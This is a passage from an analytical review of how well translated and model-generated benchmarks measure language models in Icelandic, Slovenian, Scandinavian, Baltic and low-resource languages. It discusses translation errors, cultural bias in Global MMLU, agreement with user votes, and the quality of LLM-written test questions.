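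With the errors that GPT-5.2 marked, β_T was −0.41, so an error multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.66 (e^−0.41). This would lower a model's chance of getting an item right from 70% to about 61%, but from 95% to only about 93%. Averaged over all answers, an error was associated with a chance of success 6.76 percentage points lower. The estimates from all four sets of marks ranged from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Among items that a model had solved in English, they ranged from 6.1 to 10.7 points.

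GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in the items behind 63% of the answers, so the overall loss would be about 4.3 points (0.63 × 6.76 ≈ 4.3). But when Thellmann and colleagues used the regression to predict each model's score without any errors, the scores rose by only 2.0 to 2.5 points, and the margins of error included zero. They don't explain the discrepancy. The predicted rise was between 3.6 and 4.6 points with errors marked by Mistral-Large, and a little over one point with those marked by Llama 4. This evidence allows only a rough estimate of the loss, between one and five points.

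The estimate has other limits, most of which Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge. A long word problem gives the software more chances to make a mistake, and it may also be harder to follow in Slovenian even when the translation is perfect. The regression would then count some of that difficulty as an effect of the error. The variable T is also crude, because a misplaced comma counts the same as a reversed question. GPT-5.2's marks nearly always matched those of professional translators on whether an item had any error, but only about half matched on the exact words at fault.

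The estimate is compatible with the average score difference of about two points between human and machine translations. Thellmann and colleagues compare real translations with hypothetical flawless ones, while Rajaee and colleagues compare them with human translations, which also contain errors. In the second comparison, errors affect both sets of scores, so some of their effect cancels out.

### Native speakers check the Icelandic tests

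The evidence so far consists of scores and, in large part, errors that other models marked. In the study by Ingimundarson and colleagues, three of the researchers, all trained in both Icelandic linguistics and language technology, read random samples of items from the Icelandic tests themselves. They labelled each item valid, flawed (with errors in spelling, grammar or vocabulary) or severely flawed (including wrong answers and obviously poor machine translation).

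They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows the six translated tests. The two versions of ARC, the American science exam, come from the two public leaderboards, one run by the Icelandic company Miðeind and the other EuroEval, which covers 18 European languages.

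| Test | Translator | Items read | Alpha | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | machine | 250 of 9,368 | 0.22 | no valid items |
| MMLU | machine | 28 of 277 | 0.31 | under 10% valid |
| ARC (EuroEval) | machine | 112 of 1,116 | 0.39 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| ARC (Miðeind) | machine | 112 of 1,119 | 0.61 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| Belebele | people | 90 of 900 | 0.49 | low share of valid items |
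| WinoGrande | people | 109 of 1,088 | 0.54 | no severely flawed items |

The low agreement on HellaSwag is less worrying than it looks, because none of the three readers called any item valid. They disagreed only about whether items were flawed or severely flawed. With no valid item among 250, the true share of valid items is very unlikely to be above about 1.2% (3/250). The MMLU result is much less certain because it rests on only 28 items, so the true share of valid ones could be nearly a quarter.

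Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both Icelandic versions of ARC, but Miðeind's has almost three times as many valid items as EuroEval's, so the name of the translation model is a poor guide to quality. Miðeind's version also has characteristic mistakes, such as giving people Icelandic names. In a question about his method for treating milk, Louis Pasteur became Louis Guðmundsson. One question in EuroEval's version consists only of the word *gös* ("gases") repeated 399 times.

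Human involvement doesn't guarantee quality either. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that Belebele's Icelandic translators used machine translation after all, because the translation confuses the country Turkey with the bird, a mistake no fluent speaker would make.

The readers often knew which tests were machine-translated and already suspected that such tests were poor, which may have made them stricter. They didn't measure how the flaws affected scores, so the audit can't show that a model's ARC score is wrong by any particular amount. A question in bad Icelandic can still be answerable. One question in EuroEval's ARC should ask which protist, a kind of simple organism, is a "bi-flagellate autotroph". The translation replaces "protist" with the Icelandic word for "antibody" but leaves the other words in English. A model can answer from the English words alone, and its score then partly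 measures its English.

### Does the order of the models change?

Thellmann and colleagues conclude that translation errors lower all models' scores about equally and so rarely change a ranking. The rank correlation between the observed order of the eight models and the order that the regression predicts without errors was above 0.999. But the regression uses a single β_T for all eight models, so removing the errors raises every model's predicted score by a similar amount and can hardly change the ranking, whatever the data are like. To test the conclusion, the regression would need a separate β_T for each model.

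There is still some reason to expect models to keep their ranking despite translation errors. Suppose a fifth of the items on a four-option test are so garbled that every model can only guess. Two models that would get 90% and 80% of the other items right will score 77% and 69% (for the first, 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 25 = 77). Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from ten points to eight, but the better model is still ahead.

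The ranking of models can change when translation errors lower some models' scores more than others'. If 63% of items have an error, two models that are two points apart will change places if the weaker one's average score on the faulty items drops by at least 3.2 points less than the stronger one's (2 / 0.63 ≈ 3.2). In the story test, Aya beat XLM-R in Russian by six points on the human translation but lost to it by three on the machine translation. In Basque, XLM-R went from last of the three models on the human translation to first on the machine translation. The comparison isn't ideal, because Rajaee and colleagues trained XLM-R for the task and only prompted the others, but they tested each model the same way on both versions.

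The MGSM scores allow a better check, since Peter and colleagues tested the same 11 models on the original and corrected versions. In Swahili, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.97, so the faults barely changed the models' order. In French it is only about 0.47. GPT-5 was second from last on the original French test, nearly seven points behind Gemma 3 27B, but scored slightly higher than Gemma on the corrected one. Number formats probably explain much of this, because the scoring program misread answers written as 2.000 but not those written as 2000. The French scores were also closer together than the Swahili ones on both versions, so small changes could move a model several places.

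A translated test can therefore usually separate a strong model from a weak one, but it is a poor basis for choosing between models a few points apart, and the top models on leaderboards are often that close.

### Comparing languages and judging a model's level

Translation errors can distort comparisons between languages more than rankings of models, because each language has its own translation. Suppose a model is equally good in two languages, but 30% of the items have an error in one and 63% in the other. If accuracy is 6.76 points lower on items with errors, the model will appear 2.2 points worse in the second language. Editing can introduce the same kind of bias. Yukhymenko and colleagues note that people corrected about 20% of the machine-translated text in Global-MMLU, so a difference between two languages may partly reflect how much correction each received.

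Large gaps are harder to attribute to translation errors. On MMMLU, OpenAI's o3 scored 15.3 points lower in Yoruba than in English. Even if every Yoruba item had an error, a penalty of 6.76 points would explain less than half of that gap. But the penalty is based on European languages, and errors in Yoruba translations may be worse. Plaza and colleagues expect languages with less text to have more translation errors, and they expect models to make more mistakes of their own in those languages, so the share of a gap caused by translation errors could be larger or smaller than in Spanish.

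A developer can check a surprising gap with little effort by having a speaker of the other language read the items that the model got right in English but wrong in translation. In the Spanish study, that meant reading 69 of 1,194 items. The speaker should also read some items that the model got right in both languages, to see whether translation errors are more common among the failures.

Claims about a model's absolute level of performance are the least reliable. A score of 91% on a translated test may mean that the model gets 9% of the questions wrong, or that it answers every sound question correctly and the other 9% are broken. Most of the measured effects lower scores, but a translated score is not a safe minimum, because grammatical clues, leftover English words and training on translated text can all raise it. Nobody has measured how often they do so in a language like Yoruba. Speakers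 of the language need to check the questions before anyone uses such a score to decide whether a model is good enough for patients or pupils.

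## Does a translated test measure what matters in the target language?

Even a perfectly translated question can depend on knowledge of another country. Ingimundarson and colleagues point to an item about why Nevada gets so little rain in ARC, the American science exam on both Icelandic leaderboards. An Icelandic pupil may understand how mountains keep rain from the land behind them and still not know where Nevada's mountains are. A model with flawless Icelandic may fail this item only because it lacks knowledge of the United States, and a model that passes has not shown that it knows anything about Iceland.

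Translated tests usually rank models in roughly the right order, especially in science and mathematics. They are much worse at showing which languages a model handles badly or whether it can answer the questions local people would ask.

### How American is MMLU?

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) presents MMLU in 42 languages and labels a sample of its questions by the kind of knowledge they require. The quality of the translations varies. For ten languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, the dataset uses OpenAI's professional translations from MMMLU. For 31 others, it uses Google Translate. Professionals then edited the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions, and volunteers edited 11 more, including Amharic and Telugu. The remaining 16, including Hausa, Igbo and Somali, are unedited machine translations.

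A language needed only 50 human-translated questions to count as volunteer-edited. Out of about 14,000 questions per language, volunteers changed 362 on average and professionals changed 789, so most of the text in these 15 languages is still Google's translation.

Singh and colleagues drew 50 English questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, to find out how much of the test depends on a particular culture. At least three people judged whether answering each question correctly required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. Singh and colleagues classified a question as culturally sensitive if at least half of its reviewers said it required any of these, and as "culturally agnostic" otherwise.

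| Field | Questions in the sample | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5.4% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18.0% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 34.7% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64.0% |
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68.0% |
| All | 2,850 | 792 | 27.8% |

Of the questions that need geographic knowledge, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. Western culture accounts for 86.5% of the cultural labels and African culture for 1.1%. The overall figure of 28% is an average that counts every subject equally, but the subjects differ greatly in size, so the share in the full test could be higher or lower.

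A question can depend on culture through its subject or only through its wording. One item requires the test-taker to find the false statement among four about voting in the United States. One option concerns people with a GED, an American certificate for those who left school without a diploma. A translator can explain the abbreviation, but the question will still be about American voters. Another item is about the opportunity cost of a "Mom & Pop" business, meaning what the owners could have earned by using their resources elsewhere. The economics is the same everywhere, so the translator only needs to replace "Mom & Pop" with "family business". The labels describe the English questions, so some items labelled sensitive may become neutral in a good translation.

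The label is also broader than it sounds. In the guidance given to annotators, which is included in a longer version of the paper (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), Hume's philosophy, logical fallacies and measurements in miles all count as cultural or regional knowledge. A philosophy student in Lagos may well need to know about Hume, so a question labelled sensitive may still be relevant there. Researchers can use the labels to leave out the questions about American voters. But Singh and colleagues added no questions about Nigeria to the Yoruba version, so even its neutral questions don't test a model on the places where people speak Yoruba.

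### Do the sensitive questions change the ranking?

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample, then separately on the culturally neutral and culturally sensitive questions. On the neutral questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving 3.7 places in total. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, moving 7.3 places in total. Singh and colleagues conclude that cultural sensitivity significantly affects rankings and recommend that developers report the two scores separately.

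The recommendation is sensible, but the sensitive questions would probably have produced larger shifts even without any effect of culture. Let N be a model's score on the neutral questions and S its score on the sensitive ones. Its score on the whole sample is then W = 0.72N + 0.28S, which gives:

W − N = 0.28(S − N)

W − S = 0.72(N − S)

The sensitive score is always 2.6 times as far from the overall score as the neutral score is, because the sample has 792 sensitive questions and 2,058 neutral ones. With fewer questions, the sensitive score also varies more by chance.

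The two parts also differ in subject. More than half of the sensitive questions come from the humanities, while 45% of the neutral ones are science and mathematics. A model that is good at history and bad at algebra will do better on the sensitive part, whatever it knows about other cultures. This difference probably explains why models did better on the sensitive questions, with the large open models averaging 66.8% on them and 61.6% on the neutral ones. But in a smaller version of the test, with 200 questions of each kind per language, models scored lower on the sensitive questions.

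### Tests and users' votes

Another way to judge a translated test is to check whether users prefer the models that score well on it. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. Wu and colleagues compared these ratings with the scores of 30 models on eight translated benchmarks, separately for each of five languages. The table shows the rank correlations.

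| Translated test | Chinese | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | – | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Global-MMLU | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
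| MMLU, machine-translated | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| XQuAD (reading) | 0.11 | – | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Wu and colleagues also gave the models CMMLU, a collection of questions from Chinese exams. Scores on it correlated with the Chinese votes at 0.68, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for the two translations of MMLU. They conclude that translation is not enough and that languages need tests of their own.

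One native test in one language is limited evidence. With 30 models, the margin of error runs from about 0.43 to 0.84 for the correlation of 0.68, and from about 0.14 to 0.71 for the correlation of 0.47. Both tests used the same models, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than these overlapping ranges suggest, but the difference could still be much smaller than it looks. All 30 were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and some dated from 2023, so the result may not hold for today's strongest systems.

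The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of translation, because CMMLU has different questions from MMLU, on different subjects and probably of different difficulty. Wu and colleagues don't report the correlation between the English MMLU and English speakers' votes. If it were also around 0.5, the weakness would lie in MMLU itself. Votes are also an imperfect standard, because many of them don't measure a model's knowledge of subjects such as law or history. In a sample of requests from Chatbot Arena and a similar collection, between 30% and 45% in every language were writing tasks, such as drafting a cover letter.

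A second case, from Korean, shows the same pattern. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) cites work by Son and colleagues in which KMMLU, a Korean test, had a correlation of 0.94 with a human ranking of models, compared with 0.86 for a translated MMLU. Both correlations are high, so a developer who had only the translation would still have ranked the models much as people did. But Chinese and Korean both have plenty of text, and there is no comparable figure for a language like Hausa.

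In the table's Chinese results, however, scores on the translated science and mathematics tests matched users' judgments more closely than scores on the native exam did, which fits poorly with the conclusion. A test's subject seems to have mattered more than its original language.

### Local questions in 31 languages

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) allows a cleaner comparison. For each of 31 languages, native speakers wrote 500 questions on topics of local interest, each with a short answer that the model must write itself. Translators then put the English set into the other 30 languages. A model can be tested in Bengali, for example, on one set of questions written by Bengali speakers and another translated from English. Both sets have the same format, and their writers were given the same instructions.

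The study tested 11 models on half of the questions, 250 per set. None did well; the best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 34.4% on the local questions. Across all languages, the three strongest models averaged less than one percentage point higher on the local questions than on the translated ones.

Although that average is near zero, the differences in individual languages were large and went in both directions. GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on the local questions than on the translated ones in one language, and 14 points higher in another. With sets of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about eight points, and somewhat more in the most extreme of 30 languages, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 22. The languages also ranked differently on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.54 for Gemini, so a developer looking for a model's weakest languages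 would get two rather different lists.

The models, by contrast, ranked in exactly the same order on both sets. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions may be good enough for comparing models on average, but not for deciding which languages to work on.

Like other separately written tests, the local sets may differ in difficulty. Tagalog had the second-highest average score, which Hupkes and Bogoychev attributed to easier questions.

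Translating the local questions into English helps show whether a low score comes from hard questions or from a model's weakness in the language. Bengali ranked 26th among the languages when models answered its questions in Bengali and fourth when they answered the same questions in English. The models evidently contained a fair amount of information about Bengali topics but were weak in the language.

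Most languages showed the opposite pattern. Gemini did 6.1 points better on average when it answered local questions in the local language than in English, and GPT-4o did 3.1 points better. Both are generally stronger in English, but models probably learn many local facts from local-language text and do not fully carry them over to other languages. Of the questions that Gemini got right in at least one of the two languages, it got only 46% right in both. A benchmark translated from English, with questions about American voters and "Mom & Pop" shops, leaves most of that local knowledge untested.

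### Seven native tests against translated MMLU

Most neglected languages have no native test, so it would be useful to know how well a translated test can replace one. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined this with seven native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They paired each test with about 2,800 of the labelled MMLU questions, which DeepL had translated into the same language. They then gave both tests in each pair to 29 models with 0.4 billion to 123 billion parameters.

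Their first step was to compare the order of the models. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that counts pairs. If C pairs of models come in the same order on both tests and D pairs come in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The 29 models form 406 pairs. Agreement was highest, at 0.89, for Skolprov, a collection of questions from the Swedish university entrance exam and from licensing exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and audiologists. At that level, about 22 pairs are ranked in the opposite order. Agreement was lowest, at 0.51, for SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events, with about 100 pairs reversed.

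High agreement can be trivial, however. Almost any test will put a model with 123 billion parameters above one with 0.4 billion, even if the two tests have nothing else in common. The second step was therefore to fit two regressions for each pairing:

Model 1: y = a + b·log(size) + c·r

Model 2: y = a + b·log(size) + c·r + β·x

Here y is a model's score on the native test, r is its score on the reading test Belebele in the same language, and x is its score on the translated MMLU. Size is a rough measure of a model's general strength, and r is a rough measure of how well it reads the language. The regressions are nested, since the first is the second with β = 0. If the second predicts the native scores no better than the first, the translated MMLU adds no information about those scores beyond a model's size and reading score.

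The table shows how much of the variation in native scores each regression explains (R²). For Skolprov, size and reading explain 85.6%. Adding the translated MMLU raises this to 98.4%, explaining nearly nine-tenths of the remaining variation.

| Native test | Sensitive items | τ | Size and reading | With translated MMLU | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish exams) | 14% | 0.89 | 85.6% | 98.4% | robust |
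| Exam-ET (Estonian school exams) | 45% | 0.88 | 95.4% | 97.9% | robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian (local exams) | 69% | 0.87 | 89.0% | 96.5% | robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes) | 86% | 0.85 | 93.4% | 97.5% | robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 95% | 0.82 | 95.1% | 96.0% | marginal |
| INCLUDE, Estonian (local exams) | 17% | 0.72 | 81.8% | 87.7% | marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | 35.3% | 38.8% | null |

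The last column rates how stable each improvement was. Thellmann and colleagues refitted the regressions on 5,000 random samples of 29 models, drawn from their list with repeats allowed. They also refitted them with each of the 17 model families left out in turn. A pairing is robust if the improvement is statistically significant, the range of β across the random samples excludes zero, and β stays positive and significant whichever family is left out. It is marginal if the improvement is significant but the pairing fails one of the other checks. The Danish result, for example, is no longer significant when the Cohere, Llama or Qwen family is left out.

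The translated test may still be a good guide despite the marginal result. Model size and reading scores already explain 95.1% of the variation in the Danish scores, which leaves little for anything else to explain, and the two Danish tests still rank the models in much the same order. Controlling for reading also makes it harder for the translated test to show an effect, because the reading scores come from Belebele, which is itself a translated benchmark. The regressions therefore measure only what one translated test adds to another.

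A further check added each model's English MMLU score, in case the translated score only reflected familiarity with MMLU's content. Six of the seven pairings were still significant. The exception was the pairing with SwedishFacts (p = 0.092), though its range of β now lay just above zero.

### Is it local content or the form of the answer?

Thellmann and colleagues interpret the results as a gradient, in which translated MMLU substitutes better for a native test the more the test's content overlaps with MMLU. Skolprov, which is mostly medicine, mathematics and physics, fits this well. The Norwegian quizzes fit less well, since the result is robust even though 86% of their questions depend on culture or region. The Estonian INCLUDE result is marginal even though only 17% of its questions do, perhaps because there are only 224 of them. With only seven pairings, the table makes the gradient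 plausible but doesn't establish it.

The one clear failure, SwedishFacts, may also be due to the test's format. It is the only test in which the model must write its own answer, while MMLU and the other six are multiple choice. Recognising the right name among four is easier than recalling it, and the difference in difficulty may vary between models. The Danish citizenship questions are almost as local as SwedishFacts but are multiple choice, and their agreement with translated MMLU was 0.82, compared with 0.51 for SwedishFacts.

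MultiLoKo gives another reason to suspect that answer format affects how models rank. Its local and translated questions both required written answers, and the models ranked in the same order on both. But that ranking averages over many languages, so it could hide disagreements within individual languages. Giving the same 29 models a multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts would help determine whether format affects the ranking.

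The study also provides no direct evidence about the languages that most need a substitute. The five languages it covers are all official languages of European countries with plenty of schools, publishers and digital text. DeepL translates into them fairly well, and a Swedish medical exam has a lot in common with an American one. A farmer's questions in Amharic may overlap much less with MMLU, and the translation is likely to be worse. Thellmann and colleagues caution against assuming the same pattern for low-resource languages elsewhere.

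### Two studies of the same labels

Thellmann and colleagues used the labels from *Global MMLU* to rank their 29 models separately on neutral and sensitive questions. The two rankings were nearly the same, with τ between 0.91 and 0.94 in English and the five translations. This result seems to contradict *Global MMLU*, which found noticeably larger shifts on the sensitive questions and warned that these questions distort rankings.

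Putting both results on the same scale removes part of the contradiction. Fourteen models form 91 pairs. If two neighbours swap, one pair is reversed and each model moves one place. A total movement of 7.3 places therefore means at least 3.65 reversed pairs, and always fewer than 7.3. This gives a Kendall's τ between 0.84 and 0.92, only a little below the range in the newer study.

The studies' methods can explain at least some of the remaining difference. Thellmann and colleagues compared the neutral questions with the sensitive ones, using equal numbers of each, 741 in most languages. Singh and colleagues compared each part with the whole, which made the neutral part look more stable than the sensitive one. The choice of models also matters. The largest model in the newer study is more than 300 times the size of the smallest, and models that far apart rarely change rank. The 14 models in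 the older study were closer in strength, so small differences in their scores could reorder them. Nobody has yet put the same models through both procedures, so how much each cause contributes is unknown.

The older result is more relevant to a developer choosing among similar models, because those are the models whose rankings change. Neither result shows whether translated MMLU covers local knowledge, since the neutral and sensitive questions both come from the same English test, and the sensitive ones are mostly about the United States. Two models can rank in the same order on algebra and American voting behaviour but in a different order on Estonian history.

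### What carries over

Translated tests are easiest to justify in subjects whose answers don't depend on where the reader lives. Only 23 of the 950 science and mathematics questions in the *Global MMLU* sample needed cultural or regional knowledge. The translated mathematics and science tests also had the highest or nearly the highest correlations with users' votes in all five languages. Of the native tests, translated MMLU best predicted Skolprov, where 465 of the 545 questions are medical or come from a mathematics and physics exam. Writing new algebra problems in every language might add little to what a good translation already measures.

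Annotators marked only 19 of 350 medical questions as sensitive, but that count may be too low. The right treatment can differ between countries, as the example of osteoporosis in Germany and the United States showed, so a translated question can have a different correct answer in its new country. An annotator who sees only the English version and knows only one country's guidelines has no reason to notice this. Besides a translator, a test for a health service would need a local doctor to check the answer key.

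Wu and colleagues suggest that translated mathematics tests agree so well with users' judgments because reasoning depends little on the language and so loses little in translation. For the same reason, a good score on these tests, as on PluraMath, is weak evidence of how well a model writes in the language.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) offers further evidence of this. In round-trip translation, a model translates a text into other languages and back again, and a judge compares the result with the original. The model must therefore both read and write each language. The study found a disconnect between scores on reasoning benchmarks and proficiency in other languages. Its ranking of models was largely consistent with users' votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Quality fell steeply on routes through low-resource languages, where the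 best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 75.4 and the next best averaged 43.7.

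## Can language models write the missing tests?

A language model can draft thousands of test questions from texts in a language that has no tests, and a program can produce as many by altering real sentences. Where speakers of the language have checked the unedited questions, a large share had faults. The best results came when a model wrote the drafts and a speaker corrected them.

### Questions from Wikipedia

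*MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) describes a reading test with 1.22 million questions in 306 languages, all written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each Wikipedia article, the model wrote two to ten questions in the article's language, with short answers copied word for word from the text. A program discarded any answer that did not appear in the article. The model then reworded each question without seeing the article, so that a test-taker could not find the answer just by matching words. Smart stopped at about 5,000 questions per language, but in 101 languages the articles ran out first.

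Simonsen, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025) had already used this method in *FoQA* for Faroese, the language of the Faroe Islands. In their example of the rewording step, an article says that Jane Smith is an executive with a red bike, and the question "What colour is Jane Smith's bike?" becomes "What colour is the executive's bicycle?"

The only human check of MultiWikiQA covered 30 languages. Smart asked 156 volunteers to rate 50 questions each for fluency, from one to three stars, and every language averaged above two stars ("mostly natural"). But Smart told them to ignore whether a question could be answered, so the ratings don't show whether the questions and answers are correct.

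The articles can also be faulty. The 306 languages include Greenlandic, and people who did not speak it wrote almost all of its Wikipedia. A model that writes questions from those articles copies its answers from text in bad Greenlandic.

### With and without a speaker's corrections

Icelandic has one test of each kind, and Ingimundarson and colleagues sampled both in their audit of the Icelandic leaderboards. Fewer than half of the 250 MultiWikiQA items they read were valid. One item comes with an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and asks which married couple had a son named Sigurjón Nordal. The article never mentions a Sigurjón, and the recorded answer is Salvör's parents. The automatic check could not catch the mistake because the parents' names appear in the article. It may have arisen in the rewording step, when the model no longer had the article.

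IcelandicQA, the corrected test, did much better, though it also had some errors. *WikiQA-IS* (Arnardóttir, Einarsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same test under that name. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the drafts and scored each article and question from 0 to 1 for quality and relevance to Icelandic culture or history. A program kept those with at least 0.7 on both. A spelling and grammar corrector then changed 26% of the questions and 42% of the answers. The audit names GPT-4o instead, but the makers used that model only to mark answers and sort the questions by type.

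Finally, a native speaker with a degree in linguistics reviewed 2,116 drafts based on Wikipedia and kept 1,900 of them, or 90%, though most of these still needed some correction. Of 274 drafts based on news articles, the reviewer kept only 100. The makers attribute this to the news having less to do with culture and history.

The two tests also used different models, and only IcelandicQA had the relevance filter and the grammar corrector, so the speaker's corrections may not explain the whole difference in quality. They probably explain much of it, given the Faroese results. Simonsen and colleagues had a native speaker review 4,130 drafts by GPT-4 Turbo, which they had chosen for its good results in Faroese. Only 1,759, or 43%, were right as written. Most of the errors were grammatical, such as a wrong gender or a missing preposition before a year. The model also used Icelandic words and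 regularly wrote *høvuðsbýur* ("main city") for "capital", which is *høvuðsstaður*.

### Sentences that a program breaks

Grammar tests can be written without a language model. *ScandEval* (Nielsen, 2023) introduced ScaLA, a test for the Scandinavian languages in which the task is to tell correct sentences from faulty ones. A program takes real sentences and breaks some of them by deleting a word or swapping two neighbouring words. But deleting a word doesn't always make a sentence wrong. The Danish *Den røde bil er stor* ("The red car is big") is still correct without *røde* ("red"). The program therefore never deletes adjectives, adverbs or numbers, and it deletes a noun only if there is no other noun next to it.

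These rules were not enough for Icelandic. Most of the Icelandic sentences come from speeches in parliament, and one begins "Regarding the proportion of small fishing boats in this bill". The program deleted the word for "bill", leaving "in this", which is equally good Icelandic. The answer key lists the sentence as faulty, so a model that correctly accepts it loses a point. In another item, the parliamentary record's note "Speaker rings" interrupts a sentence that the key lists as correct. Nielsen had assumed that the original sentences were grammatical and checked only a Danish sample.

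In *DaLA*, Barmina, Norman and colleagues (2025) improved on the method by starting from real mistakes. They studied the most common errors in written Danish, wrote 14 kinds of corruption to imitate them, and checked the results by hand and automatically. Models scored lower on this test than on existing ones, and it seemed to separate better models from weaker ones more clearly. But this approach requires a record of real errors and people who can interpret it. Icelandic has such a record, and EuroEval, one of the two Icelandic leaderboards, labels a sentence ungrammatical if a proofreader corrected it. Ingimundarson and colleagues sampled 250 sentences and found that the proofreader had corrected the style in 39 of them.

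A program can also fill in a template, such as "The [noun] near the [plural noun] is/are old". The correct answer is always known, provided that whoever wrote the template knows the grammar. But random nouns produce strange sentences, and a model can get every item right by making the verb agree with the first noun, without understanding anything else.

### One model writes and another checks

Some benchmark makers use a second model to check the first model's work. Filandrianos and colleagues did this in 2025 for GAMBIT+, which tests whether programs that score translations give higher scores to those with masculine job titles. It pairs each English sentence, about a professor or a writer for example, with two translations that should differ only in grammatical gender. This works in Italian, which has *il professore* and *la professoressa*.

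Test pairs that contrast a masculine job title with a feminine one do not work well in Icelandic, where people use masculine job titles for women as well as men. Ingimundarson and colleagues cite a list of 394 Icelandic occupation terms, of which 381 are masculine and eight feminine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the translations, therefore invented feminine forms, including one for "writer". For "nuclear power plant operator", it invented the job title, used the same word in both versions and added "(fem.)" to one of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model in the same family, then checked the pairs and accepted 86.75% of the Icelandic ones, the lowest share of any language in the test. Ingimundarson and colleagues believe the true quality is lower still. A scoring program that rates the masculine version higher may do so only because the feminine word is invented.

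The value of a second model depends on how many of the first model's mistakes it recognises. Let e be the share of drafts with a fault and c the share of those faults that the checker catches. If it never rejects a good draft, the share of faulty items in the finished test is:

e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

About 57% of the Faroese drafts were faulty (e ≈ 0.57). If a checker caught and removed 80% of the faulty items, 21% of the finished test would still be faulty. If it caught only 30%, the figure would be 48%. A checker with the same gaps in its Faroese as the writer may well accept "main city" for "capital" too.

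The problem becomes circular when models also mark the answers and take the test. One model could write a question in poor Fongbe, another could answer it, also in poor Fongbe, and a third could mark the answer as correct. The score would be high, although a speaker might not understand the question or the answer. This is a risk for MultiWikiQA, which includes Fongbe. Speakers gave only 2.2 out of 5 to Fongbe translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model than the one that wrote the benchmark's questions.

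### Do models do better on tests they wrote?

If a model did better on its own questions than on other people's, a test it wrote would favour it over other models. Simonsen and colleagues checked for this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the Faroese questions that it had written and the reviewer had corrected, in both the original and the corrected wording. It did significantly better on the corrected versions, so any advantage from its own faulty Faroese was evidently smaller than the benefit of a clear question. The comparison provides little evidence about whether the model tends to choose topics it does well on, since both versions covered the same topics.

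The Icelandic results don't suggest a large advantage either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on IcelandicQA with 44.7%, while the GPT-4 models scored between 23.8% and 31.0%. But a stronger model can score highest even on a test that favours another model, and a speaker had corrected most of the questions, which may have reduced any advantage.

Some evidence suggests that a model has an advantage when a related model translates the prompts. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) compared Aya Expanse 8B with Google's Gemma 2 9B on 250 human-written prompts in five languages. They then had four systems translate the prompts into another language and back, and repeated the comparison. GPT-4o chose the better answer in both comparisons. With the original prompts, Aya won by an average of 18 percentage points.

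| Translator | Translation quality (0–100) | Change in Aya's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 93.7 | +2 |
| Command A | 92.8 | +5 |
| NLLB | 90.0 | +6 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 90.6 | +14 |

Aya's lead grew most when a larger Aya model had translated the prompts. Poor translation alone doesn't explain this, because NLLB's translations were slightly worse and had less than half the effect. Command A also comes from Cohere, the company behind Aya, but its translations had slightly less effect than NLLB's. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that Aya handles translated prompts better because it was trained on similar text. The experiment compared only two models, in languages with plenty of text, and the translation models worked from existing prompts instead of writing new ones. The result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure the advantage a model would have on a test it wrote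 in Hausa.

### How well do model judges agree with speakers?

Researchers increasingly use language models to judge free-form test answers, often without checking whether the models can do so in the language concerned. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight included no comparison with human or reference judgments, and three of those eight covered low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Another paper presented a judge of dialogues in five languages but compared it with people's ratings only in English, where a check was least needed.

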